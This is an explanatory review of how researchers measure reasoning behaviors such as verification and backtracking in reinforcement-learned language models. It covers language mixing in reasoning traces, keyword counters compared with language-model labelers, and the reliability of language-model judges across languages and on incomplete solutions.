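Li and colleagues studied only English and Chinese. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) covered 15 input languages, 18 school and university subjects, and logic puzzles at seven levels of difficulty. They identified the language of each line of a trace and computed the entropy of the language mix, which is 0 when every line is in the same language and grows as the lines spread over more languages. A trace with 90% of its lines in one language and 10% in another has an entropy of about 0.33, using natural logarithms.

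Models mostly kept to the input language when it was English or Chinese. When the input was in Arabic, French, Hindi or Japanese, they often reasoned partly in English or Chinese. The final answers were usually in the language of the question, so someone who reads only the answers could miss the mixing.

Entropy also rose with difficulty. For the 70-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.11 on elementary, 0.32 on high school and 0.39 on college mathematics. Li and colleagues likewise found that QwQ-32B-Preview switched slightly more often per token in longer answers. Checking is most useful on hard problems, so if mixing causes a labeler to miss checks, it probably misses the most on those problems.

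The choice of detector affects how much mixing a study reports. Wang and colleagues' method assigns one language to each line, so it would probably classify the line with "undefined" as Chinese and miss the switch. A single language ratio for the whole trace hides even more. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning in Greek, notes that such a ratio cannot reveal an isolated stretch of another language in the middle of a trace. The study therefore relies on people's sentence-by-sentence language labels for about 150 traces per condition.

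Some language mixing is only quotation. Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025), in *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, studied s1, a family of models fine-tuned on 1,000 English reasoning examples. When they gave s1 questions in Japanese, Russian, Thai or Chinese, at least 92.5% of the sentences in its reasoning were entirely in English. Most of the rest followed a pattern they call quote-and-think, in which the model quotes a phrase from the question and then interprets it in English. In one example, the reasoning quotes the Japanese for "half of that", followed by a question about whether it refers to the blue fiber mentioned earlier.

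Yong and colleagues trace this quoting to s1's training examples, 68.3% of which quote phrases in a similar way. s1's own fine-tuning did not use outcome rewards. The quoted phrases should cause little trouble for an English labeler, because the reasoning around them stays in English. They can still inflate a measure of mixing, since a detector that looks for any foreign character would classify these traces as mixed.

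### Whether mixing improves accuracy

Outcome rewards will encourage language mixing if it helps a model reach correct answers. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from writing any English words in its answers to Chinese prompts. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points (a net loss of 28 of the 500 problems; paired test, p = 0.0017).

The same restriction to Chinese instead improved the model's performance on 118 fill-in questions from the Gaokao, the Chinese college entrance examination. Li and colleagues suggest that switching to English hurt performance on these questions because the training data contained more Gaokao-style problems in Chinese. They also acknowledge that blocking words may itself harm performance, because it prevents the model from choosing the token it otherwise would. Some of the 5.6-point loss may come from that interference.

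Li and colleagues then tested individual switches, preventing those the model would have made and forcing others where both languages were likely. In the test portion of the MATH500 data, 241 of 2,144 switches turned a wrong answer into a correct one, 207 did the reverse, and the remaining 79% did not change whether the answer was correct. They also trained a small classifier to predict which switches would help. When it guided the model's choice of language, accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the Gaokao questions. Across five divisions of the data, the standard deviations were 1.0 and 2.1 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

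Other results suggest that the choice of language matters more than mixing itself. Wang and colleagues restricted distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 to one script at a time on logic puzzles. Restricting the models to the question's own script made little difference to accuracy in English and Chinese, but restricting them to the Latin script on Hindi questions raised accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms. Yong and colleagues found that forcing the 32-billion-parameter s1 to reason in the question's language instead of English lowered accuracy by less than 1 point for widely used languages and by 7.4 points for less common ones.

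Training can shrink these differences. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, trained models with a reward either for reasoning in English or for reasoning in the language of the question. Reasoning in English scored an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points higher, depending on the model. Because they rewarded the choice of language directly, their experiment measures how each language affects performance, but not how a model's language would drift without such a reward.

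Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, analyzed 7,000 traces from 15 models in 18 languages. After adjusting for model, language and question difficulty, they found no significant link between how densely a trace switches languages and whether its answer is correct. In a larger collection of more than 80,000 traces, including some from models they had fine-tuned, dense switching was associated with wrong answers. *x1* (2026) reports a positive link between switching and correct answers on two mathematics benchmarks, but it amounts to less than a percentage point.

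Language mixing can therefore help or hurt, depending on the model and the task, though most individual switches make no difference. The effects are strongest when the model switches to a language it reasons better in, which is consistent with the training runs where the model reasoned almost entirely in English by the end.

### Switches at moments of doubt

Li and colleagues describe four patterns in QwQ-32B-Preview's answers. In the most common, the model switches languages for a short phrase that is more precise or compact in the other language. For example, "undefined" is one token in English, while each of its two Chinese equivalents takes two. The model also uses English for technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity". Neither kind of switch should cause a labeler much difficulty, because a borrowed term seldom determines whether a sentence contains a check.

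The other two patterns are more troublesome. The model switches to English for stock reasoning phrases, as in "wait a minute, 我需要确认一下这个结论" ("I need to double-check this conclusion"). It also changes language entirely when it is stuck. In one example, it writes in Chinese that it may need to simplify further, then continues in English with "maybe I made a mistake in calculating the cross product".

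Labelers look for verification and backtracking in these places, so labeling errors may be concentrated in the behaviors that researchers want to count. This is an inference from a handful of examples, since Li and colleagues did not label behaviors or count how often each pattern occurs. If it is right, the share of foreign words in a trace poorly predicts how many checks a labeler will miss.

Suppose a Chinese trace contains ten checks and 4% of its words are English, about the average for QwQ-32B-Preview. If the English words were spread evenly, a counter that searches only for Chinese phrases would miss few checks. But if six checks begin with "wait" and contain none of those phrases, it would miss all six. A counter that searches for English words would find only those six. If the model had used "wait" for only two of its ten checks at an earlier checkpoint, the English count would triple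 between checkpoints even though the number of checks had not changed.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) attributes models' use of the word "wait" mainly to training data that contains reasoning traces, and finds that outcome-based reinforcement learning tends to make the word more frequent in models that already use it. In MiMo-7B, it rose from 4.95 to 6.62 uses per 1,000 tokens. A model that learned "wait" from English examples could plausibly carry it into Chinese traces, in place of a Chinese phrase with the same function, and use it more as training proceeds. The paper does not establish that this substitution happens.

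Li and colleagues note that full switches tend to occur on harder problems and that the model often fails even after switching. A labeler that handles these switches poorly would therefore miss more backtracking in failed attempts than in successful ones. Partly because of this error, a researcher could then conclude that backtracking leads to correct answers.

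## Open replications: keyword counts and language-model labelers on the same traces

Within months of R1-Zero's release, several research groups repeated its training recipe on smaller open models. Like DeepSeek, they wanted to know whether reinforcement learning makes a model check and revise its work more often. Some counted reflective words and also had a language model label the same traces. In one training run, the count of reflective words stayed flat while reflection labels became clearly more frequent.

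### How one labeling pipeline spread

The language-model labels in these studies follow the four-question method that Gandhi and colleagues published in March 2025, with GPT-4o-mini as the labeler. Their Countdown traces were at most 1,024 tokens long. Each question included examples, such as "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22" for verification. The researchers averaged the counts across traces and plotted them against training steps.

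They ran GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 to make the labels reproducible, but they don't report how often it agreed with human readers, so the labels could still be wrong.

Another of their experiments offers some indirect support. They had a larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B, look for the same behaviors in mathematical web pages, and sorted the pages into a set rich in the behaviors and a control set with few. Llama-3.2-3B improved on Countdown about as much as Qwen-2.5-3B if it first trained on the rich set, but only a little if it first trained on the control set. Qwen-2.5-32B also rewrote the pages, though, and the researchers told it to include the behaviors only when rewriting the rich set, so the difference may come more from the rewriting than from the labels. Web pages are also easier to read than the traces of a model whose wording has drifted.

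Other researchers then adapted the pipeline. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) switched to the larger GPT-4o and asked about all the behaviors in one prompt. They replaced backward chaining, which did not suit their problems, with enumeration (working through the possible cases). They reported the share of responses that contained each behavior instead of average counts. In *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o almost the same prompt to compare how training methods change these behaviors.

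Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reward Steering*, compared 398 pairs of traces instead of checkpoints. In each pair, the model wrote one trace normally and the other while the researchers adjusted its internal activity. GPT-4o marked five renamed behaviors as present or absent. The share of traces marked as containing "course correction", the behavior closest to backtracking, was 20 percentage points higher among the adjusted traces.

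Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, trained a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 to reason more briefly and labeled its traces with GPT-4.1-mini. They reported each behavior as a share of all labeled behaviors, and backtracking fell from over 30% to just above 10%. That share can fall even if the model backtracks as often as before. For example, if backtracking stays at 30 instances while other behaviors rise from 70 to 170, its share drops from 30% to 15%.

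The later papers do little to establish how accurate the labels are. Zeng and colleagues read some of GPT-4o's labels themselves but give no rate of agreement. Tan and colleagues and *Latent Reward Steering* report no comparison with human labels, and neither does the main text of *Learn to Reason Efficiently*. The pipeline was still in use in 2026, but none of these papers reports its sensitivity or specificity for either readable or unreadable traces.

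### Flat keywords and rising labels on DeepSeek-Math-7B

Zeng and colleagues trained ten base models on about 8,000 mathematics problems each. They applied reinforcement learning directly after text-prediction training, as with R1-Zero. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0, with no reward for format.

They compared the two kinds of labeling on DeepSeek-Math-7B, an older and much smaller DeepSeek model. During training, its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 11.3% to 29.2%, and its responses grew from around 300 tokens to more than 1,200. The keyword counter looked for seven terms, including:

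- "recheck", "rethink", "retry" and "try again"
- "wait", "alternatively" and "however"

The share of these keywords stayed low and hardly changed, while the share of responses in which GPT-4o recognized behaviors rose clearly. To find out why, Zeng and colleagues read behaviors that GPT-4o had marked and found that many contained none of the seven keywords. They concluded that keywords alone cannot capture these behaviors.

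Their examples show that this list misses a lot. In one trace about prime numbers, the trained model writes "Let's check" before testing each candidate. Neither "check" nor "verify" is on the list, although both are among DeepSeek's ten words. In another trace, Mistral-Small-24B abandons a failed solution with "Let's try another possibility", which does not match "try again". A longer English list would have caught both, so part of the disagreement comes from the choice of words rather than a limit of keyword counting.

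Other examples are less convincing. Zeng and colleagues present one trace as containing verification and backtracking without any of the keywords on their list, but the trace contains "Let's try again", and "try again" is on the list.

In another example, the model finds the angle between two lines. Zeng and colleagues describe this as implicit verification because, they say, the model recalculates the dot product and the lengths of two vectors before it finds the angle. But in the trace they print, the model calculates each value only once, as a standard step in finding the angle, and has no earlier result to confirm. This would not count as verification under a stricter rubric, such as the Apriel-Reasoner rule that verification needs an existing result to check. GPT-4o appears to have wrongly labeled the example as verification, and the human review accepted the label.

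A correct label also records only that the model tried to check its work, not that the check was sound. In the trace with "Let's try again", the problem requires the average of two numbers to be 42. The model gets 23, tries again, gets 27 and accepts it. The answer happens to be correct, but the model never satisfied the condition it was checking.

The review therefore supports the claim that the seven keywords miss real checks, but it provides little evidence about GPT-4o's accuracy. Zeng and colleagues read behaviors that GPT-4o had already marked, so they could not find those it had missed. They also don't report how many of the marked behaviors they rejected.

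Zeng and colleagues describe the flat keyword curve as the proportion of the keywords in the model's responses, which could mean the share of responses that contain a keyword or the share of words that are keywords. If it is the share of words, the number of keywords per response roughly quadrupled along with response length, and the two methods disagree much less than they appear to.

### Other reasons for the labels to rise

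The wording of the prompt may have encouraged false alarms. Zeng and colleagues told GPT-4o to "actively identify and emphasize" beneficial behaviors, and encouraged it to identify others that were not on the list. They also asked for an example of each behavior from the trace, and for an empty list if the trace showed no such behaviors. These safeguards make it harder for GPT-4o to invent a behavior, but it can still quote an ordinary calculation as an example of verification. Tan and colleagues removed the word "actively" but kept "identify and emphasize".

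A constant false-positive rate would not create a trend, but false positives probably become more common as responses grow longer and more orderly. A 1,200-token solution contains many more sentences that the labeler could mistake for a check than a short, broken response does. The observed rate of checking would then rise during training even if the true rate did not.

Longer responses would also receive these labels more often even if the labeler made no errors. If each 300-token stretch independently has a 10% chance of containing a check, then 10% of 300-token responses contain at least one, compared with 34% of 1,200-token responses (1 − 0.9⁴), a 3.4-fold rise. Zeng and colleagues report increases of about three- to fourfold in verification and enumeration for DeepSeek-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. They also note that the behavior labels rise and fall with response length,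 which they interpret as a shift in how the models reason, but the same pattern could appear just because longer responses have more room for checks.

Readability seems to have improved in this run, which is a further complication. Zeng and colleagues print four responses from DeepSeek-Math-7B before training. One is a question about what the user means by a "set of points". Another is a fragment about putting multiples in a bracket, followed by a list of numbers. A third repeats the phrase "which is true if and only if" without reaching an answer. The fourth looks like an ordinary solution but is wrong. After training, the model writes an orderly solution to all four problems.

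If outputs like these are common early in training, the label counts can rise because the model learns to attempt the problem at all. Suppose that 30% of early responses and 90% of late ones are coherent solutions, and that a third of coherent solutions contain verification at both times. The share of all responses with verification then triples, from 10% to 30%, even though a coherent solution is no more likely to include a check than before. GPT-4o could still be labeling every response correctly, since the incoherent ones shown here don't seem to contain hidden checks. These examples illustrate the contrast before and after training, so they may overstate how incoherent a typical early response was.

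In the same study, Mistral-7B-v0.1's responses grew longer, as the other models' did, but an unusually large share hit the length limit. When Zeng and colleagues read them, they found "incoherent, mixed-language gibberish". GPT-4o's labels for this model stayed low throughout training, which they took as further evidence that its reasoning was not developing.

That is a reasonable interpretation, but the labels would also be low if GPT-4o could not recognize checks in such text. After training, the model solved 75.0% of grade-school problems, up from 21.2%, so its responses to those problems can't all have been useless. However, the behavior labels came from OlympiadBench, a much harder set on which it solved only 4.1%. Zeng and colleagues do not report whether the gibberish was concentrated on hard problems. If it was, the labels describe failed responses, and a researcher could not conclude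 from them that the model also failed to check its work on easier problems.

### A stricter word list and a cross-check

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether models reflect on their work before reinforcement learning. They sampled base models' responses to 500 mathematics questions, with eight responses per question at each of ten temperatures, or 40,000 in all. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1-Zero, already wrote remarks such as "Wait, I'm overthinking". R1-Zero reflected more often, so reinforcement learning seems to have made an existing behavior more frequent.

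Base models often wander off topic, and a common word in such text may have nothing to do with reflection. Liu and colleagues therefore left out "wait" and "try again", which they found produced frequent false alarms, and kept 15 more specific terms:

- "recheck", "double-check", "check again", "verify again"
- "rethink", "think again", "reconsider", "reassess", "reanalyze"
- "reevaluate", "re-evaluate", "reevaluation", "reexamine", "re-examine", "go over the steps"

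Only "recheck" and "rethink" also appear on Zeng and colleagues' list. A trace full of "wait" and "however" would score highly on one list and zero on the other.

The models also preferred different terms. The Qwen2.5 models used a wide range, including "double-check", "re-examine" and "verify again". The DeepSeek models never wrote "re-evaluate", "re-examine" or "verify again", and the Llama models often wrote "think again". Liu and colleagues suggest that these differences come from each family's training text. A keyword list built from Qwen's responses could therefore make a Llama or DeepSeek model look less reflective than it is.

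Vocabulary may also explain why the same seven keywords performed so differently in two studies. On DeepSeek-Math-7B, they missed the rise that GPT-4o detected. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently*, their frequency per token fell along with the share of backtracking that GPT-4.1-mini detected, although it partly recovered later in training. The model in that study had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, where words like "wait" are common, so the keywords probably matched its wording better.

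To catch reflection that contains no listed term, Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini classify the responses. Both methods raised false alarms:

- In one response, the model describes a search procedure with the words "increase *k* and check again". The keyword counter marks this as reflection, although "check again" is part of the procedure and not a second look at earlier work.
- In another, the model looks for the greatest number below 500 that is divisible by both 3 and 4. It tries 496, finds that 3 does not divide it, and moves on to 492. GPT-4o-mini marks this as reflection, but Liu and colleagues do not.

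They judge the 492 example more strictly than Zeng and colleagues judge the angle example. They do not count rejecting a candidate that fails a test as reflection, while Zeng and colleagues count an ordinary calculation as verification. Researchers often use both labels as evidence of an "aha moment", but the two studies' rates are not comparable.

Liu and colleagues combined the two methods so that each could remove the other's false alarms. This works if a response is counted as containing reflection only when both methods mark it, as their explanation implies. If the keyword counter has a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.98, the language model has 0.90 for both, and their errors are independent, the combination wrongly marks 0.2% of responses without reflection (0.02 × 0.10). But it catches only 45% of responses with reflection (0.50 × 0.90).

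The combined method misses more reflection when a trace's wording departs from the keyword list. If a response must contain a listed English term, the method cannot count a check written in Chinese, private shorthand or unlisted English words, even when the language model detects it. It therefore loses the implicit reflection that the language model was supposed to add.

Liu and colleagues print excerpts from three DeepSeek-V3-Base responses as evidence that the base model already reflects, but none of the excerpts contains any of the 15 listed terms. One contains "Let's try again", which the list deliberately excludes. Another contains "verify the problem conditions again", which a search for "verify again" would miss because of the words in between. The combined method would reject all three responses unless a listed term appears in the parts left out of the excerpts.

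Accepting many misses in return for fewer false alarms makes sense here because Liu and colleagues, when comparing the detectors, counted a question as showing reflection if at least one of its eight responses did. With a false-alarm rate of 2% per response, about 15% of questions would be counted even if no response contained reflection (1 − 0.98⁸). This measure also exaggerates how common reflection is. If 10% of responses contain reflection, about 57% of questions are counted.

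### Longer responses and the training algorithm

Liu and colleagues warn that GPT-4o-mini can misclassify responses, particularly long and complex ones. R1-Zero's responses are about eight times as long as those of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model it was trained from. Correct responses averaged 4,965 characters, up from 621, and incorrect ones averaged 8,206, up from 1,039. If the labeler's error rate grows with length, some of the difference it finds between the two models comes from labeling errors.

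Some of the extra length may come from the training algorithm. DeepSeek's published version divides each response's training signal by the number of tokens in it. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore receives a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens does, so training favors longer wrong answers. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and a related adjustment, wrong answers no longer grew steadily longer.

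Padding of this kind would inflate DeepSeek's word count, but it can't explain all the growth in R1-Zero's responses. Correct answers lengthened by about the same factor, even though the same division favors shorter responses when the answer is correct. Liu and colleagues say incorrect answers are longer partly because harder questions need more steps and also produce more mistakes.

### Unreadable responses in category 0

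GPT-4o-mini sorted each response into one of four categories:

| Category | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Off-topic, nonsensical, incoherent, overly repetitive or without logical reasoning |
| 1 | Attempts the question without self-reflection |
| 2 | Shows self-reflection, with or without a listed term |
| 3 | Consists only of Python code, without self-reflection |

Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to first decide whether a response was off-topic or otherwise irrelevant, mark it 0 if so, and look for self-reflection only in the remaining responses. This order is a sensible precaution for base models, because it prevents a stray "recheck" in rambling text from counting as self-reflection.

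A conflicting rule in the rubric requires GPT-4o-mini to choose category 2 whenever a response shows any self-reflection, "regardless of correctness or answer quality". A mostly incoherent response that includes a genuine check therefore fits both category 0 and category 2. Liu and colleagues do not explain which rule takes precedence, although the order of the instructions favors category 0.

An example from Zeng and colleagues shows how this could happen in ordinary English. A small Qwen model, trained with reinforcement learning, solves a puzzle about a two-digit number and finds that the difference has the wrong sign. It writes "Let's recheck the conditions" several times, solves the same two equations again and keeps getting 58. Zeng and colleagues present this as backtracking. Under Liu and colleagues' rubric, GPT-4o-mini could label it 2 for the rechecking or 0 for the repetition.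 If models become more repetitive during training, the choice of label would affect the trend.

The effect on a measured rate can be large. Suppose 40% of responses contain reflection at both an early and a late checkpoint, and the rate is the same for readable and unreadable responses. The labeler makes no mistakes on readable responses but puts every unreadable one in category 0. The unreadable share rises from 5% at the early checkpoint to 30% at the late one.

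| Per 1,000 responses | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable | 50 | 300 |
| Readable | 950 | 700 |
| Readable, with reflection | 380 | 280 |
| Unreadable, with reflection | 20 | 120 |
| True rate of reflection | 40% | 40% |
| Reported rate of reflection | 38% | 28% |

The reported rate falls by 10 percentage points even though the model reflects just as often as before. The labeler misses every reflection in an unreadable response, so its sensitivity drops from 0.95 to 0.70. A reader who sees only the reported rate cannot tell this from a real decline.

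Dividing by the readable responses alone gives the right rate only if readable and unreadable responses contain reflection equally often. This example assumes they do, so 380 of 950 and 280 of 700 both come to 40%. But QwQ-32B-Preview tends to switch languages when it expresses doubt about its work, which suggests that the rates may differ. Suppose 60% of unreadable responses contain reflection, while the overall rate stays at 40%. Reflection would then appear in 370 of the 950 readable responses at the early checkpoint and 220 of the 700 at the late one. The rate among readable responses would fall from 39% to 31%, so leaving out the unreadable ones would still create a false decline. Publishing the size of category 0 at each checkpoint would at least let readers calculate bounds on the true rate.

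The rubric probably affects the labels for language mixing less than those for other kinds of drift. It doesn't list mixed languages as a reason to choose category 0, and a labeler that reads both languages has no reason to call the response incoherent. Token soup clearly belongs in category 0. The label for private shorthand is harder to predict, because a labeler could mistake a sensible step for nonsense.

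Category 0 can also distort comparisons of accuracy between responses with and without reflection. Liu and colleagues made such a comparison on questions where R1-Zero had reflected in at least one of eight responses, sampling 100 new responses to each question. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without.

If the group without reflection included incoherent responses, its accuracy would have looked too low. Suppose that 40 of the 100 responses to a question reflect, and 24 of them (60%) are correct. Another 40 are readable but do not reflect, and 24 of these are also correct. The remaining 20 are gibberish, and all are wrong. The group without reflection then has 24 correct answers out of 60, or 40%, so reflection appears to raise accuracy by 20 percentage points even though readable responses are equally accurate with or without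 it. This error would favor reflection, so it would strengthen Liu and colleagues' conclusion that reflection does not necessarily make R1-Zero's answers more accurate.

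## Language-model judges tested on other languages, incomplete reasoning and newer models

The replications do not report how accurate their language-model labelers are on any traces. Some evidence comes from research on judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. Much like a behavior labeler, a judge receives a text and a rubric and returns a verdict. Researchers have tested judges on other languages, mixed-language text, reasoning with missing steps and answers from newer models. None of these studies measures a behavior labeler's error at each checkpoint as traces drift, so the evidence that drift distorts behavior labels is indirect.

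### The same answers in different languages

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) gave five judges the same content in different languages. The tests covered 25 languages and five tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and summaries. In one version, the judges marked each answer correct or incorrect. All were reference answers, so a perfect judge would have accepted every one.

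Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if a judge's verdicts always agree across languages and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. The average was about 0.3. That sounds alarming, but a low kappa doesn't mean that most verdicts changed. If a judge accepts a share p of the answers, its verdicts in two languages would agree by chance at a rate of p² + (1 − p)², and the actual agreement is:

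agreement = chance + kappa × (1 − chance)

The last column below applies this formula to some of the published figures.

| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Kappa | Agreement between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading comprehension | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 85.0% | 0.24 | 80% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, reading comprehension | 79.0% | 0.07 | 69% |

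GPT-3.5 has a much lower kappa on reading comprehension than GPT-4o has on summaries, yet GPT-3.5's verdicts changed far less often. Because every answer was correct, the share the judge accepted equals its sensitivity. The test doesn't measure specificity, which would require wrong answers.

Fu and Liu also compared the verdicts in each language with those in English. On reading comprehension, the kappas for Spanish and German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. Agreement was generally weaker for languages with less training data, such as Arabic and Telugu. On mathematics, kappa was around 0.2 overall, and one judge's verdicts in Telugu had a kappa of 0.002, no better than chance. A labeler will therefore probably have more trouble with a trace that switches to Telugu than with one that switches to Spanish.

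When GPT-4o graded reading comprehension from 1 to 5, asking it to explain its grades raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.32. Adding detailed rules for each grade then lowered kappa to 0.22.

Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, tested newer judges on a mix of correct and incorrect answers. GPT-4.1 correctly judged 94.6% of story endings and 82.8% of answers about cause and effect, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar accuracy. A judge that is wrong 5.4% of the time on average can give different verdicts in two languages on at most about 11% of items. Fu and Lu's kappas for these two judges, between 0.18 and 0.44, look too low for that level of agreement. They probably calculated kappa from whether each verdict was right, instead of from the verdicts themselves.

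*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that judges scored identical content 0.4 to 0.5 points apart on a 5-point scale depending on its language. Hindi and Hebrew received the highest scores, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. If a labeler marks a behavior whenever a score passes a threshold, a change of language alone could change how many traces it marks.

The direction of the bias depends on the test. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that most judges favor an English answer over one in another language, whichever is correct. But in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, reward models, which are trained to score answers, gave English the lowest scores. Researchers therefore can't correct for language with one standard adjustment.

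Many researchers also use judges without testing them in this way. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used judges on several languages or on languages with little training data. It finds that researchers tend to trust the judges too much and often rely on only one.

### Comparing a judge with human ratings

Agreement between languages can't show which verdict is right. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, compared a judge's verdicts with their own ratings of a sample of short answers in six languages, including Chinese. Nine small models had written the answers, and the researchers had specified a language for each. The judge, M-Prometheus-14B, agreed with the human rating on:

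- 81.5% of answers in the requested language
- 74.3% of answers in another language
- 70.2% of answers that mixed languages

The gap remained even though the judge was instructed not to penalize mixed or unexpected languages. Language may not be the whole cause, though. The judge agreed with people on 89.8% of trivia answers but only 69.3% of multiple-choice answers. If mixed-language answers were more common on the multiple-choice questions, agreement would be lower for mixed-language answers even if language had no effect.

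The judge's error also seemed to vary by language. On questions about history, geography and culture, the judge and the human raters accepted the same share of answers when the researchers asked the models for English. When the researchers asked for Chinese, the judge's acceptance rate was 11.3 percentage points lower than the raters'. A model that moved from English to Chinese during training could therefore appear to get worse even if it hadn't. However, each figure is based on only about 50 answers, and across the whole sample the models followed requests for English 34% of the time.

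On the multiple-choice questions, relying on the judge would have hidden most of the accuracy gap between English and Hindi. When Yeom and colleagues checked only which option a model had chosen, accuracy was 19.8 points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones, though faulty Hindi translations account for some of that gap. With the judge's labels, the gap was only 3.8 points. The judge accepted 66.0% of the sampled multiple-choice answers, while people accepted 37.9%, and its specificity was 0.526, which together imply a sensitivity of about 0.97. If these error rates had been the same in both languages, they would have roughly halved the gap, to about 10 points, so the judge was probably more lenient on Hindi questions.

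### Verdicts on mixed Chinese and English

Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, tested judges on text that mixes Chinese and English. The test used 419 instructions, each with two answers, one of which followed it better. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote every item in Chinese and in a mixture of the two languages. Four judges then chose the better answer in each version, seeing each pair of answers in both orders.

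| Judge | Correct, English | Correct, Chinese | Correct, mixed | Verdicts that changed from English to mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 77.9% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 12.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.5% | 74.0% | 73.9% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.5% | 83.3% | 82.3% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 10.7% |

Mixed text reduced accuracy by 3.0 to 5.9 points, about as much as Chinese text did. More verdicts changed than these losses suggest, because some changes corrected mistakes. For GPT-4.1 mini, about 9% of verdicts went from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right.

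The share of changed verdicts is hard to interpret without a baseline. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 12.1% of verdicts in English, and rewording an item in English might change some too. The loss of accuracy is better evidence of a language effect, because all four judges did worse and the differences are statistically significant. Mixed text also made judges more sensitive to answer order, with swaps changing 18.1% of verdicts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share changed by swapping rose from 10.3% in English to 22.2% in mixed text.

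No bilingual person checked the rewritten items. If GPT-4.1 mini fixed a mistake in the worse answer, for example, a changed verdict could have been justified. Yin flagged 19 suspicious items with an automatic check, and removing them made little difference. In another test, Yin had the judges compare an English answer with its Chinese translation. Most verdicts were ties, and the rest favored the Chinese version more often than the English one.

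A loss of this size would have only a small effect on most behavior trends. If a labeler's sensitivity fell by 6 points, a true rate of 40% would appear to fall by 2.4 points (0.06 × 40%), far too little to create or hide the three- to fourfold increases that Zeng and colleagues reported. But the loss could be larger for a labeler than for Yin's judges. The judges compared whole answers, in which one hard phrase may not matter much. A labeler may depend on a single phrase, and QwQ-32B-Preview sometimes switches languages just as it begins to write that its work may be wrong.

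### Comprehension of mixed-language text

Mixing languages may hurt comprehension more in one direction than the other. In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced nouns in English test questions and passages with nouns from another language, and also put English nouns into text in other languages. They tested eight open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on reading comprehension, general knowledge and logical inference. The table shows the range of accuracy changes across the models, in percentage points.

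| Other language | Its nouns in English text | English nouns in its text |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −3 to −8 | −1 to +7 |
| Arabic | −3 to −11 | +1 to +13 |
| German | −3 to −8 | 0 to +4 |
| French | −3 to −7 | 0 to +3 |

English nouns helped most when a model was weak in the surrounding language. If the same is true of labelers, Chinese words in an English trace are more likely to cause errors than an English "wait" in a Chinese trace, which should cause little difficulty. The small model in the Tina training run is an example of the more error-prone case, since it answered English problems and mixed languages in every response by the end of the run.

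Mohamed and colleagues also added an instruction explaining that the text mixed two languages. On English text with Chinese nouns, this raised the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 65% to 72%, above its 69% on plain English. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy fell from 67% to 50%. A researcher who adds such a warning to a rubric therefore needs to test it on the labeler that will use it.

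*Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) reports an average performance drop of about 11% across 16 mixed language pairs. Mixed text also led models to make unsupported claims and illogical leaps in their reasoning. A labeler that reasons before choosing a label could make the same kinds of mistakes.

These tests may exaggerate the problem for labelers, because answering a knowledge question is usually harder than recognizing "let me check" in Chinese. They also can't show how a labeler would handle private shorthand.

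### Missing steps that judges overlook

Terse traces pose a different problem, because a labeler may have to guess what is missing. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, took 450 mathematics solutions in which human annotators had approved every step and deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps in the middle part of each. In a typical 13-step solution, the heaviest deletion removed six of the eight middle steps.

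GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini then scored from 0 to 4 how complete the reasoning was. For the reference scores, GPT-4.1 also received the original solution and the deleted steps.

| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

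All three judges overrated the incomplete solutions. The two GPT-4.1 columns compare the same model with and without knowledge of the missing steps. At 70% deletion, its average score was 2.95 when it saw only the remaining text and 2.17 when it also saw the deleted steps. However, no person checked the reference scores, and seeing a list of deleted steps may have made GPT-4.1 too harsh.

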